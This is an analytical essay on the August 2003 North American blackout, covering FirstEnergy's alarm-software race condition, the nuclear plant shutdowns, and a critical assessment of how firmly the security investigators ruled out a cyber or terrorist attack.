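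At 16:10:45 the Northeast and most of Ontario separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. This island had too little generation to meet demand and soon broke into smaller islands. Ontario's automatic equipment cut off 7,800 megawatts of demand in two steps, but the province's grid still collapsed at 16:11:58. Most of New England survived because its generation roughly matched its demand. Québec largely escaped because it was connected to its neighbours mainly by direct-current links, which do not pass on swings in frequency. In all, at least 508 generating units at 265 power stations shut down.

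### Why FirstEnergy's alarms failed

FirstEnergy had used XA/21, a General Electric (GE) control system, in Ohio since 1995. The system's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new readings waiting to be checked piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force dated the failure from the last valid alarm, at 14:14. An operator's log also has an entry at that time about the loss of alarms, but the operator may have added it later.

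At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. The stalled program transferred automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The servers sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer technicians, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostic checks showed every program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The technicians did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back, and the operators did not mention the alarms to them until 15:42. The two groups then discussed restarting the entire system, but the operators feared losing their remaining view of the grid. A full restart early the next morning fixed the problem.

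Most of the control system kept working all afternoon, collecting accurate readings and sending them to the Midwest operator and American Electric Power. If FirstEnergy's operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays by hand, although screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take 59 seconds while both servers were down. But the system had no alarm for this failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

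Finding the fault in the program took much longer than restarting it. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, described the search in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). About half a dozen GE employees, working with FirstEnergy and the consultancy KEMA, went through roughly a million lines of code. The Blaster worm could not have infected the XA/21, which did not run on Windows, but GE did not immediately rule out that the worm had played some part. The team eventually reproduced the crash at GE's laboratory in Florida. They had to add delays to the code while feeding it alarm data.

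The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in an unlucky order. Two parts of the software shared a data structure, and a coding mistake let both write to it at once. Writes within the same few milliseconds could corrupt the data, and on 14 August the alarm program then went into an endless loop. The delays presumably helped by making such a collision more likely. According to Unum, GE's customers had run the system for more than three million hours without anyone noticing the fault.

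Unum said the team found the bug about eight weeks after the blackout, which would be early October. FirstEnergy's spokesman, Ralph DiNicola, gave a later date in *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, an Associated Press report published by CRN. He said the companies had traced the trouble to the software by late October and finished the repair on 19 November, the day the Interim Report came out. GE sent the repair to its more than 100 other customers the next day. The public did not hear about the bug until February 2004. The Task Force had therefore published its account of the causes while its members were still unsure whether the fault lay in the software or in FirstEnergy's computers.

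The published explanation of the bug comes from GE and FirstEnergy, which both had reason to prefer a rare, subtle bug to a careless one. The laboratory test makes their account credible, but it is less clear what triggered the bug that day. Joseph Bucciero, a KEMA executive, told the Associated Press that the bug surfaced because many unusual things were happening at once, and that three FirstEnergy lines had already short-circuited. The lines can't have failed before the bug surfaced if the alarms stopped at 14:14, since the first of the three did not fail until 15:05.

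Unum doubted that more testing would have found the error, but Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that makers of critical systems ignored a large body of research on building reliable software. Neumann had a point about the industry, but FirstEnergy could also have protected itself against bugs that nobody had found. Its alarms had failed before, in other ways, and it still had no procedure to ensure that operators knew whether their monitoring tools were working.

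ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) quoted an order requiring FirstEnergy to install every necessary repair to its XA/21 software until it replaced the system. FirstEnergy had decided to replace it well before the blackout. The Register reported that the Task Force wanted the two governments to require every utility with an XA/21 to check with GE that the fault had been dealt with.

### The four groups of causes

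The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes of the Ohio failure into four groups:

1. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was, and FirstEnergy ran it with unsuitable voltage limits.
2. FirstEnergy did not recognise that conditions on its system were getting worse.
3. FirstEnergy did not control the trees along its lines.
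4. The reliability coordinators did not give effective help. The Midwest operator relied on out-of-date information, and it had no agreed procedure with PJM for problems near their common boundary.

The software bug is not on this list. It was one reason FirstEnergy didn't know the state of its own grid, along with the lack of backup monitoring tools and poor communication between operators and computer staff. Most of the items are failures by organisations, as expected from how the Task Force defined a cause.

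The Final Report added a finding that FirstEnergy had been running the area with hardly any voltage margin. The company accepted voltages as low as 90% of the nominal level, while the investigators considered 95% the proper minimum. If the Perry plant had shut down just after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, the area would have been close to a voltage collapse. Of the Task Force's findings, this one has the least direct link to the blackout. The three lines failed because of trees, while carrying loads within their emergency ratings, and the Task Force itself rejected the theory that a voltage collapse had caused the cascade.

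Perry kept running until the cascade, so this danger never materialised. The finding matters mainly because FirstEnergy had no equipment to cut off customers automatically when the voltage fell. A company that had studied its weaknesses might have installed it, and the investigators thought it could have stopped the blackout in Ohio. Simulations could not show whether FirstEnergy would have done so, which remains a matter of judgement.

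Between the Interim Report and the Final Report, NERC also dropped two violations from its list and added three, for a total of seven. This count was still provisional, because NERC had not finished reviewing the planning standards when the Final Report came out.

### What the nuclear plants did

Nine American reactors and seven Canadian ones shut down rapidly during the blackout. Four more in Canada disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power. The Nuclear Working Group wanted to know whether any of them had caused the outage, helped it spread or created a serious safety problem.

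In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent questions to the plants through the inspectors it keeps at each one. Its staff then compared the answers with the plants' designs to see whether the equipment had worked as intended. They also exchanged information with the electrical investigators, who had more reliable times. Perry's was the first of the nine American nuclear generators to disconnect, at 16:10:42, almost five minutes after the Sammis–Star line failed. That was far too late for any of the nine to have started the blackout.

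The way the plants shut down pointed to the same conclusion. Automatic protection shut down all nine, and the group found no sign that operators had shut them down deliberately. At Indian Point 2 and 3, north of New York City, the grid's frequency fell so low that the pumps circulating water through the reactors stopped, and the reactors shut down to protect their fuel. At FitzPatrick and Nine Mile 2, on Lake Ontario, as the frequency swung, the controls opened and closed the turbine valves so rapidly that hydraulic pressure dropped. Another 70 American reactors registered the disturbance but stayed connected to the grid.

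The American reactors remained safe, but some plants had problems. Fermi 2 in Michigan lost cooling to its spent-fuel pool for about 26 hours, and the water reached 55°C. At Ginna, in New York state, a valve in the wrong position led to damage to a backup water pump, but other pumps supplied the water needed. Several plants lost outside power and had to use emergency diesel generators.

The group concluded that the shutdowns had not "triggered the outage or inappropriately contributed to its spread". The word "inappropriately" matters because a reactor that shuts down as designed still takes power away from a grid that is short of it, and the group did not count this as a fault. Its tests could show that the plants had followed their designs, but not whether those designs suited a grid under stress.

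The Canadian findings were separate because the reactors differ greatly in design and because each regulator wanted a standalone document. At Bruce B and Pickering B, swings in frequency or voltage disconnected the generators. At Darlington, the swings first reduced the output of four reactors, and their generators then disconnected. Three reactors at Bruce B and one at Darlington returned to 60% power and rejoined the grid within six hours. None of the nine American reactors that shut down rejoined the grid until 17 August. American plants need outside power to start, and their operators must first complete a long list of checks and repairs.

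Both nuclear recommendations concerned Canada. The first was for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission to ask the two reactor operators, Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, to review their procedures and training for adjuster rods. These rods absorb neutrons, and operators can withdraw them to help keep a reactor running after its power has dropped. The second was for the Commission to buy backup generators for itself, because its head office is in Ottawa, which had lost power in the blackout.

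### Gaps in the technical evidence

Generator owners gave no useful explanation for 40% of the units that shut down during or after the cascade. Some of the others had apparently shut down to protect themselves when conditions did not justify it, or before automatic load shedding could restore the balance between supply and demand. These early shutdowns made the blackout faster and larger.

The missing explanations hardly affect the account of how the blackout began. Only 29 generators shut down between the failure of Sammis–Star and the separation of Ohio from Pennsylvania, while more than 400 shut down after the Northeast had become an electrical island. The investigators reconstructed events in Ohio from logs, recordings and burnt trees, and did not need the owners' answers. The account of the last minute or so is weaker. The investigators' simulation had reached only 16:10:40 when the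 Final Report came out, and the Task Force called its explanations of later events its best hypotheses.

Some smaller questions about Ohio also went unanswered. The investigators never worked out why some of FirstEnergy's remote terminals failed and others did not. They also found that FirstEnergy's emergency rating for the Sammis–Star line was about a fifth higher than the one its neighbours and the reliability coordinators used. When PJM warned FirstEnergy at 15:56 that the line was over its emergency limit, the company could not confirm it. The investigators could not establish when the rating had changed or why the change had not been shared with everyone concerned.

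## How did the security group look for an attack?

The Security Working Group found no evidence that anyone had caused the blackout deliberately. Its investigators looked for traces of an attacker in intelligence reports, computer networks and control rooms, and checked whether any of the causes the electrical engineers had found could have resulted from malice. They relied mostly on interviews and records that others had already gathered, and interviewed only seven organisations, all American.

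The search for an attack began during the blackout, before the security group existed. In mid-September 2003 Robert Liscouski, the group's American co-chair, told two House subcommittees how his part of Homeland Security had responded. According to Government Executive's *Federal officials detail response to August blackout* (2003), Liscouski's cyber division had looked into a possible computer attack, and officials had checked earlier and current intelligence for signs of "a bad actor". They had no evidence of a criminal or terrorist attack but were still investigating whether the blackout was computer-related, which was a separate question because computers can fail without being attacked.

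### The group's task and its limits

The security group had to determine what part, if any, a malicious cyber event had played in causing or contributing to the blackout. It defined such an event as "the manipulation of data, software or hardware for the purpose of deliberately disrupting" the systems used to generate and deliver electricity. This would include an outsider breaking into a utility's network or an employee tampering with a server.

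The definition depends on the attacker's purpose, so it does not cover a worm that disrupts a utility by accident. The group's separate finding on worms and viruses was therefore necessary.

The group's scope excluded power lines, transformers and other equipment outside the computer systems. It was available to investigate physical security breaches unrelated to computers, but it learned of none. It also did not cover the blackout's effects on other essential services, which Homeland Security and Canada's public-safety department studied separately.

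The security group used the Electric System Working Group's analysis to identify the organisations closest to the causes of the outage, and interviewed them. They were FirstEnergy, American Electric Power, the Midwest Independent System Operator, PJM, General Electric's power systems division, FirstEnergy's regional reliability council (the East Central Area Reliability Coordinating Agreement) and Cinergy, the utility that owned the disconnected line in Indiana.

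The group stated that its findings applied only to these seven. Choosing them was sensible, because trouble in Ontario at 16:10 could not have started a failure that had been building in Ohio for two hours. But it meant a joint group with eight Canadian seats interviewed no Canadian power company.

The investigators worked in six sub-teams, whose experts came from government, industry and universities.

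### Computer networks and the Blaster worm

The cyber analysis sub-team, led by CERT/CC and the RCMP, examined whether anyone had used computer networks to cause or contribute to the outage. It reviewed NERC's standards to learn how well the industry protected itself and asked vendors about known flaws in their products.

The security group's members first had to learn how the grid worked. On 22 and 23 August they met power engineers in Baltimore so that each side could understand what an investigation would need. On 8 September they attended a fact-finding meeting in Newark, New Jersey, where every company involved in the outage answered questions about what happened before, during and after it. They took part in interviews with FirstEnergy's grid operators on 8 and 9 October and with Cinergy's on 10 October. This was about eight weeks after the blackout, and General Electric's engineers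 were only just finding the bug that had stopped FirstEnergy's alarms.

The sub-team relied on a study of the Blaster worm made for the National Communications System, the part of Homeland Security responsible for emergency communications. The study used a model of internet traffic to look for a correlation between the worm and the outage. The group cited the study to support its finding that worms and viruses had no significant impact on power generation and delivery, but did not publish the study's figures or method.

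Blaster was so widespread that its activity could have coincided with the blackout by chance. A clear mismatch in timing would be more informative than a match, because a worm that disrupted the grid should have disrupted the networks of the companies concerned before their equipment failed. Without the figures, however, readers cannot tell how closely the comparison reflected activity on those companies' networks.

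The worm could have done harm without infecting a control system. According to the news report *Blaster worm linked to severity of blackout* (2003), it slowed several communications lines between data centres that utilities used to manage the grid. Gary Seifert, a researcher at an Energy Department laboratory in Idaho, said that the worm had not affected the control systems internally but had "most certainly affected the timeliness of the data" they received from other networks. He thought this had compounded the problems.

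Seifert may well have been right that some data arrived late, but that didn't cause FirstEnergy's alarm program to freeze or the trouble with the Midwest operator's state estimator. Late data could still have made the cascade harder for other control rooms to follow, a possibility the group's published finding does not discuss separately.

Liscouski had also told Congress that the facilities involved had numerous computer connections with companies that the blackout did not affect. A worm moving along those connections might have caused trouble at those companies too. This is only weak evidence against a worm because, as Liscouski also said, the industry's systems varied widely in age and sophistication, and some were presumably more vulnerable than others.

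### Intelligence and the al-Qaeda claim

The intelligence analysis sub-team, led by Homeland Security and the RCMP, worked with police and intelligence agencies at several levels of government to collect and review whatever information they had on the outage. It found no report, from before, during or after the blackout, of a specific terrorist plan against energy infrastructure. It also found no report of suspicious activity near the power stations or lines in question. The general warning from late July did not match the outage, because it concerned explosions and there had been none.

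The sub-team had a claim of responsibility to consider. On 18 August the newspaper Al-Hayat published excerpts from a communiqué attributed to al-Qaeda, which it said came from the website of the International Islamic Media Center. According to the communiqué, the brigades of Abu Fahes Al Masri had hit two main power plants supplying the eastern United States, as well as industrial cities in both countries. They had supposedly acted on Osama bin Laden's orders, to strike at the American economy and give the Iraqi people a present. The communiqué described the economic damage at length but did not explain how anyone had carried out the sabotage.

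The claim that an attack on two power plants started the blackout was specific enough to check against the engineers' account, which contradicted it. The blackout started when lines touched trees in Ohio, and nearly all the power stations that shut down did so after the cascade had begun. The sub-team found no sign of deliberate physical damage to power stations or lines that day, and attributed the few cases of line damage to natural events.

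The group's record gave little reason to believe its claim. In his testimony of 4 September, Mefford called the claim "no more than wishful thinking" and told Congress that the FBI had no information confirming that the group, which he called the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigade, even existed. The group had also claimed on the internet to have bombed the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta on 5 August and caused a plane crash in Kenya on 19 July.

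The sub-team also noted two items that did not claim responsibility for the blackout. On 26 August, a conservative Iranian newspaper published a commentary on how terrorists might use computers to attack water, electricity and transport systems. On 4 September, a participant in a jihadist chat room wrote that sleeper cells linked to al-Qaeda had used the outage as cover to enter the United States from Canada. If true, this would have been a serious matter for border police but would not have explained the power failure.

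Mefford also testified that the FBI's Cyber Division, working with Homeland Security, had so far found no indication of a malicious intrusion or of any worm or virus attack, and that the bureau was helping to preserve and analyse the power companies' computer logs. The officials called their conclusions preliminary, according to *Blackout/Homeland Security* (Robinson, 2003), a Voice of America report on the hearing. Neither Mefford nor Cofer Black, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, would speculate about whether a computer attack could cause a blackout, leaving that question to people who knew more about power generation.

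Seven months later the Security Working Group quoted Mefford as further evidence against the al-Qaeda claim. His statement adds limited support because the FBI had two members on the group and supplied some of its information, so it was hardly an independent check on the group's findings. The engineers' evidence about how the blackout began is a much better reason to reject the claim.

### Control rooms, procedures and supporting equipment

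Three other sub-teams looked at the buildings, working practices and equipment around the computers. The US Secret Service and the RCMP, both of which had experience assessing security at energy facilities, led the physical analysis. They wanted to know whether an outsider or an employee had entered a data centre or control room and done something that helped cause the outage.

This sub-team drew up questions about where server rooms were, who could enter them, and what cameras, alarms, locks, fire protection and water systems they had. It discussed these with company staff and visited sites. It also examined how the companies controlled entry to their control rooms, how secure their remote facilities were, and how staff reported unusual incidents. From the answers it concluded that there was no evidence of a physical breach. The discussions might have missed an intruder whom nobody had noticed,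 although investigators also saw the locks and cameras during their visits.

Homeland Security and Canada's public-safety department led the policies and procedures sub-team. It asked which rules the companies had followed for maintaining and upgrading their control systems, including installing security fixes. It also asked what staff were supposed to do if a computer failed, a hacker broke in or they found malicious code. This work could show whether a company had left itself open to attack, but poor maintenance would not be evidence of an attack.

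The supporting infrastructure sub-team had a Homeland Security expert as its leader and the Canadian public-safety department as co-lead. It studied the services that computers need, such as cooling, ventilation, backup power and telecommunications. An overheated server can stop as suddenly as a sabotaged one, so the investigators had to consider these services before reading anything into a crash. At each company they asked:

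- who supplied the services
- whether any had failed before or after the outage
- whether anyone had been doing maintenance, installation work, tests or exercises around that time
- whether staff kept a log or checklist of the condition of the equipment.

They also asked the vendors about maintenance problems that might have affected operations. Questions about recent work were also useful for security, since technicians may have access that other visitors do not. The group reported no separate result for this sub-team or the one on policies, but included their work in its overall conclusion.

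### Asking whether malice lay behind each cause

The root cause liaison sub-team connected the security investigation with the engineering one. As the Electric System Working Group identified possible root causes of the blackout, the sub-team discussed each with the engineers and asked whether malicious activity, physical or cyber, could be linked to it. The sub-team found no causal link between malicious activity and the outage.

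The group did not publish its reasoning for each cause, but the evidence on the main ones shows how they could be tested for sabotage. Trees were the easiest case. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's slides on the Interim Report, describes one tree under FirstEnergy's lines as more than 42 feet tall and another as 14 years old. A saboteur would be very unlikely to rely on years of tree growth when there were many faster ways to short a line.

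The Midwest operator's state estimator looked more suspicious, because an engineer had deliberately switched off its automatic trigger. In a computer log, this could suggest an insider preparing an attack. The security group found an innocent explanation in its own timeline of the computer failures, compiled from discussions with staff at the Midwest operator and FirstEnergy. Switching off the trigger was a normal and necessary step in correcting a bad result, and the engineer forgot to switch it on again.

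Later events fit that explanation. At 15:08 an engineer worked out from experience that the program was failing because the Stuart–Atlanta line was out of service. A minute later he went to the control room to tell the operators, who checked their outage schedule and wrongly told him that the line was in service. At 15:29 he asked them to call PJM, which confirmed that the line was out. Someone trying to keep the operators from seeing the state of the grid would have had no reason to keep pursuing the problem.

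The failure of FirstEnergy's alarms was the hardest case, because an intruder could also make a program freeze. Even with innocent explanations for everything else, the security group could not have ruled out an attack without knowing why the alarms had stopped. General Electric found the bug that had stopped them, and the group consulted the company about it after the Interim Report. In Canada, the electricity industry's association surveyed its members and found none that used the software.

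Utilities face attempted intrusions all the time, and most have nothing to do with any particular power failure. Rather than hunt for hackers in general, the liaison team started from the engineers' root causes, so it could concentrate on the places where an attacker would have made a difference. But the team depended on the engineers to identify those causes correctly. If an attacker had disguised sabotage as an ordinary fault and the engineers had accepted it as one, the liaison team would have had to catch their mistake.

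### How the finding changed between November and April

*Hackers Did Not Cause Blackout* (Krebs, 2003) quotes the Interim Report's provisional finding that "analysis to date provides no evidence that malicious actors are responsible for" the outage or contributed to it. In its preliminary analysis, the security group also found "no indication" that worms or viruses had "a significant effect on the power generation and delivery systems", and it promised to test this further.

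In *Internet Worms and Critical Infrastructure*, Schneier was unconvinced, pointing out that the sentence on worms covered generation and delivery but not the alarm computers. This was a fair reading of the wording, although Blaster could not have infected the alarm system.

In the Final Report the group wrote that it had found "no evidence that malicious actors caused or contributed to the power outage", dropping the earlier words "to date". It also had no evidence that worms or viruses had affected the generation and delivery systems of "the companies directly involved in the power outage". The finding on worms was now stronger, since it was no longer limited to significant effects, but also narrower, since it referred to particular companies. It still did not name the alarm computers, but the group elsewhere described their failure as unconnected with malicious activity.

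The group collected no new data between the two reports. It analysed its earlier interviews further, consulted people in the industry and decided that it already had "sufficient certainty to exclude the probability" that a malicious cyber event had directly caused the outage or significantly contributed to it. It therefore did not examine several kinds of computer records, including firewall logs. The discovery of the software bug probably justified more of the group's added confidence than the further analysis did, because the bug explained the most suspicious event of the afternoon.

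The same chapter includes the more cautious statement that a deliberate attack "cannot be ruled out entirely". The two statements are compatible if the group meant that an attack was too improbable to pursue. The group neither showed nor claimed to have shown that an attack was impossible.

Simplified versions of the finding dropped this caution. The slides presenting the Interim Report listed "No malicious cyber attack caused blackout" among its conclusions, and included the "Master Blaster computer virus" (evidently the Blaster worm) in a list of things that had not caused it. In April, SC Magazine reported a conclusion that malware had neither caused nor contributed to the blackout, although it also quoted the group's more careful wording. Most readers probably concluded from these accounts that the investigators had proved that no cyber attack or malware caused the blackout.

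### The weaknesses the group found anyway

The group found many weaknesses that an attacker could have used. At some of the companies it interviewed, unnecessary software services were running, too many people could reach sensitive systems, and staff were slow or careless about installing software patches. The group also thought that terrorists and others could already disrupt energy infrastructure by computer.

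The security group made 15 recommendations. The Task Force merged two of them with the electrical engineers' proposals on operator training and on better tools for monitoring the grid. The other 13 became recommendations 32 to 44 of the Final Report.

| No. | What the group found | What the Task Force recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Weak access controls and poor installation of repairs at some companies | Make NERC's security standards mandatory and enforce them |
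| 33 | Missing or unclear procedures for testing, upgrading and backing up control systems | Write such procedures, and have vendors supply repairs promptly |
| 34 | Inadequate security policies, especially for older systems now connected to other networks | Adopt a documented security strategy for each organisation |
| 35 | Operators and computer staff unaware of the condition of their own computers | Provide tools and training for monitoring and restoring them |
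| 36 | Poor understanding of how parts of the electric system depended on one another | Carry out a joint US–Canadian study of shared infrastructure |
| 37 | Some support staff unable to diagnose faults or carry out forensic analysis | Improve skills, tools and cooperation with vendors |
| 38 | Control systems left out of risk assessments because companies treated them as "black boxes" | Assess risks at regular intervals |
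| 39 | Bans on wireless access without periodic checks that staff obeyed them | Develop the ability to detect intrusion and surveillance |
| 40 | Visitors and non-essential staff near sensitive equipment, not always with an escort | Restrict and monitor access |
| 41 | Weaker background checks for some contractors than for employees | Issue guidance on background checks |
| 42 | Uneven reporting of security incidents | Confirm NERC's information-sharing centre as the central contact point |
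| 43 | Security staff at several companies reporting to the managers of computer support | Give security its own authority within each company |
| 44 | No sign that anyone had been gathering information on control rooms before the outage | Guard against such information-gathering anyway |

Some organisations did much better than the table suggests. The group wrote that certain companies excelled in security policy or forensic work, but did not name them or the worst performers. This avoided giving hackers a list of targets, but customers and regulators could not tell from the report which companies had the problems.

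NERC had issued a temporary computer security standard on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout, and was working on a permanent one.

The joint study also built on existing work. The two countries had agreed in a border-security declaration of December 2001 to assess threats to cross-border infrastructure. A team of American and Canadian experts began a pilot in January 2004, using a method developed at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The pilot covered selected sites along the border, including the dams and power lines at Niagara Falls. The Task Force recommended extending the work to computer systems, physical security and personnel.

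Companies did not trust the two governments to keep the information they received from becoming public under freedom-of-information laws. The recommendation on sharing information concerned this distrust, which could hamper any future inquiry. The Task Force expected a 2002 statute to remove almost all of the worry in the United States. Canada could exempt some company information from disclosure, and its public-safety department was considering stronger protection, possibly through new legislation.

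The weakness in forensic skills was a bigger problem for the group's own investigation, which had relied heavily on what people in the industry could tell it. Staff at some companies lacked the tools, documentation and training to examine their control systems for the cause of a fault. Joseph Weiss, a consultant at KEMA, told Krebs that the vast majority of American power plants and substations had no technology for detecting electronic intrusions. An operator without such technology could honestly report having seen no intruder even if there had been one.

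## How firmly did the evidence rule out an attack?

The evidence made it very unlikely that an attack started the blackout, and unlikely that one contributed to it. Most of this confidence came from the engineers, who could explain the important failures in Ohio without an attacker. The Security Working Group's search added less, because its members relied mainly on what people told them and did not examine the computer logs in which an intruder might have left traces.

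The group never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

- Police and intelligence agencies had no report of a plot.
- Investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into the buildings or computers involved.
- Ordinary faults and mistakes were enough to explain what happened.
- So an attack probably neither caused the blackout nor contributed to it.

The three premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, because a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed. How much a premise supports the conclusion depends on how surprising that premise would be if there had been an attack. Finding no signs of a break-in is strong evidence against an attack if attackers nearly always leave signs that the investigators could have seen, but weak evidence if they usually don't.

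### No report of a plot

The lack of intelligence about a plot is the weakest evidence against an attack. Someone might have noticed a large organisation planning for months, but a resentful employee or a skilled hacker working alone would have given the agencies little to intercept.

The statement about intelligence was also narrower than the conclusion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote that no report had indicated "any specific terrorist plans or operations" against energy infrastructure. The word "terrorist" would not normally cover a foreign army trying to get into a utility's computers, or an employee with a grudge. Rejecting the claim made in al-Qaeda's name also did little to support the conclusion, since it ruled out only one supposed attacker.

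### The unexamined logs

The group looked for signs of a break-in using interviews, telephone transcripts, information from police and intelligence agencies, and the electrical engineers' working documents. It then decided it did not need to analyse several other kinds of record.

| Record the group did not analyse | What such a record can show |
|---|---|
| Router logs | Which computers exchanged data, and when |
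| Firewall logs | Which outside connections got through and which the firewall blocked |
| Intrusion-detection logs | Traffic resembling a known kind of attack |
| EMS logs | Commands and faults inside the control system |
| Change-management logs | Who altered software or settings, and when |
| Physical security materials | Who entered a building or server room |

Interviews are a poor substitute for these. An operator can describe a frozen screen, but not a connection that somebody made to a server in another room. An employee who had tampered with that server would have been unlikely to admit it. The group wrote that its physical security investigators had "addressed the possibility of an insider attack", but did not explain how, or what they had concluded.

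Recommendation 37 makes the interviews, in which the group asked companies whether they had noticed an intrusion, look like even weaker evidence. The Task Force called for better forensic and diagnostic skills because support staff at some companies could not examine their own control systems for the cause of a fault. FirstEnergy's technicians, for example, had restarted the main server without noticing that the alarm program was still frozen. People who missed an ordinary fault like that might well have missed an intruder who was trying to hide.

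Other investigators did work with some of the logs. The engineers used control-system records to find out when lines had disconnected, not who had logged in. The FBI had also been helping to analyse the companies' computer logs, but the Task Force's chapter on security gives no results from that work. If the FBI checked the firewall logs and found no sign of an attack, saying so would have strengthened the finding considerably.

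The group had promised in November to test its finding about worms further, but it collected no more data. The Final Report is unclear about whether there were new interviews after November, since one passage mentions further analysis of the earlier interviews and another refers to later ones. Reanalyzing old interviews can expose a mistake in reasoning but not an intruder whom the interviewees never noticed.

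The investigators still had reasons to stop. A utility's firewall logs fill up with failed probes from all over the internet, and specialists could have spent months on seven organisations' records and found only activity unrelated to the blackout. By then, General Electric had also found an innocent explanation for the most suspicious event.

### How much rested on the engineers

An innocent explanation is most convincing when an attacker could not have faked it. The tree contacts meet this standard, because nobody could have used a computer to make trees touch lines that were within their emergency ratings. An attack on the computers therefore could not have been the blackout's only cause. At most, it could have hidden the problem from people who might have responded in time.

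Two computer failures did keep the grid operators from seeing what was happening. One involved the state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator (Midwest ISO). *How and Why the Blackout Began*, the fourth chapter of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's Interim Report, notes that the Midwest ISO considered this program still under development and not fully mature. Its staff had not yet set up the automatic links that would have told the program that the lines in Indiana and southern Ohio were out of service, so the unfinished program was working with wrong data and could be expected to give bad results.

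The other was the failure of FirstEnergy's alarms, which the Interim Report left unexplained and the software bug later accounted for. In theory, someone could have triggered the bug on purpose, but they would have had to know about a fault that the program's makers had never noticed and later struggled to reproduce. They would also have had to guess that three lines were about to touch trees, because losing the alarms does little harm when nothing else goes wrong.

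The security group also relied on the engineers to identify the organisations closest to the causes, and interviewed only those. So its failure to find an attacker does not independently confirm the engineers' account. If the engineers had overlooked a company where the trouble began, the security group would not have interviewed it.

That risk was small for the start of the blackout, because the engineers had evidence from burnt trees, relay records and a model that matched the measured flows. Even so, the group missed at least one company that its own rule might have included. Dayton Power and Light monitored the Stuart–Atlanta line, whose loss had disrupted the state estimator, and co-owned it with American Electric Power. The group interviewed American Electric Power and Cinergy, which owned the comparable line in Indiana, but not Dayton. The omission probably did not matter, because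 a tree had disconnected the line.

There is a bigger gap in the evidence about how the blackout later spread. The group interviewed no utility in New York or Ontario, and many generator owners never gave a useful explanation of why their units shut down. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with those generators, and the engineers could explain the general pattern by relays acting on overloads and falling voltage. Still, there is much better evidence that no attacker caused the blackout than that no attacker made it worse.

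### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the logs might have added. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for 14 August.

Suppose that 5% of large blackouts involve an attack. Suppose also that when there was no attack, investigators would wrongly find signs of one 2% of the time, and that when there was an attack, interviews would reveal no trace of it 60% of the time.

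Out of 10,000 blackouts, 500 would then involve an attack, and investigators who interviewed people would find no trace of it in 300 of those. They would also find no trace of an attack in 9,310 of the 9,500 blackouts without one. So of the 9,610 blackouts with no trace, 300, or about 3.1%, would involve an attack.

Suppose the investigators also read the logs, and that this cuts the share of attacks leaving no trace from 60% to 20%. Then 100 attacks would go unnoticed instead of 300, and the probability of an attack would fall to about 1.1% (100 out of 9,410).

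Suppose next that the engineers find an innocent fault, such as the alarm bug, and that they are ten times as likely to find one if there was no attack. This divides the ratio of attacks to innocent blackouts by ten. The probability of an attack falls to about 0.3% with interviews alone and to about 0.1% with the logs as well.

The starting figure of 5% is arbitrary, so the table also gives the results for 1% and 20%.

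| Probability of an attack beforehand | No trace in interviews | No trace in interviews or logs | No trace in interviews, innocent fault found | No trace in interviews or logs, innocent fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 13% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

With these numbers, finding the fault reduces the probability of an attack roughly tenfold, and reading the logs reduces it roughly threefold. That is a reasonable defence of the group's decision to stop once it knew about the bug. The logs would have been much more useful in November, when nobody had published an explanation for the alarm failure.

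The result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If attackers could easily make sabotage look like an ordinary bug, the factor would be closer to one, and finding a bug would be only weak evidence against an attack. The calculation also treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, though an attacker skilled enough to leave no trace might also be good at disguising sabotage as a bug. For the alarm bug, the factor was probably well above ten, because the bug was very hard to trigger.

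### "Exclude the probability" and "cannot be ruled out entirely"

The group used both phrases in the same chapter of the Final Report, and someone who put the chance of an attack at 0.3% could honestly have used both. "Exclude the probability" is odd English. Taken literally, it means only that an attack was not probable, but the preceding words, "sufficient certainty", make it sound like a much stronger claim.

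The second statement is also ambiguous. It follows a sentence about terrorists and others capable of disrupting energy infrastructure by computer, so "such an attack" could mean an attack on 14 August or attacks of that kind in general. If it means attacks in general, the two statements do not conflict. The group did not say which it meant, give a probability, or describe what evidence would have changed its mind.

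Elsewhere the Task Force dropped the qualifications. When it introduced its recommendations in the next chapter, it wrote that the blackout "was not caused by malicious acts". Its slides on the Interim Report list seven things that did not cause the blackout, and give reasons for six of them. For example, they rule out low voltage because FirstEnergy's voltages had stayed above 95% until 15:05. They give no reason for ruling out the seventh, the Blaster worm or a malicious cyber attack.

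On the next slide, headed "How do we know this?", the Task Force cited more than two hundred experts, extensive interviews, field visits and computer modelling, and said it had checked "all leads and issues". The audience would have assumed that someone had examined the network logs.

### Schneier's case for the worm

Schneier published his doubts in December 2003, two months before the public heard about the alarm bug. He thought the order in which FirstEnergy's computers had failed looked like a worm spreading through them. The alarms failed first, then several remote consoles, then the main server and its backup, all within 40 minutes. FirstEnergy's technicians had worked on the problem for an hour without the control room understanding it, which looked to him like people cleaning up an infection. He added that the Midwest operator's state estimator had failed on the same day, a coincidence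 he called "too obvious to ignore".

He carefully said that he did not know whether Blaster was responsible, and he rightly asked what operating system the alarm computers used and whether they were on the internet. The alarm system did not run on Windows, which counts heavily against his suggestion. The order of the failures also has a simpler explanation, because the stalled alarm program moved from the main server to the backup. Nor is a worm needed to explain why the state estimator had the wrong status for a line in Indiana.

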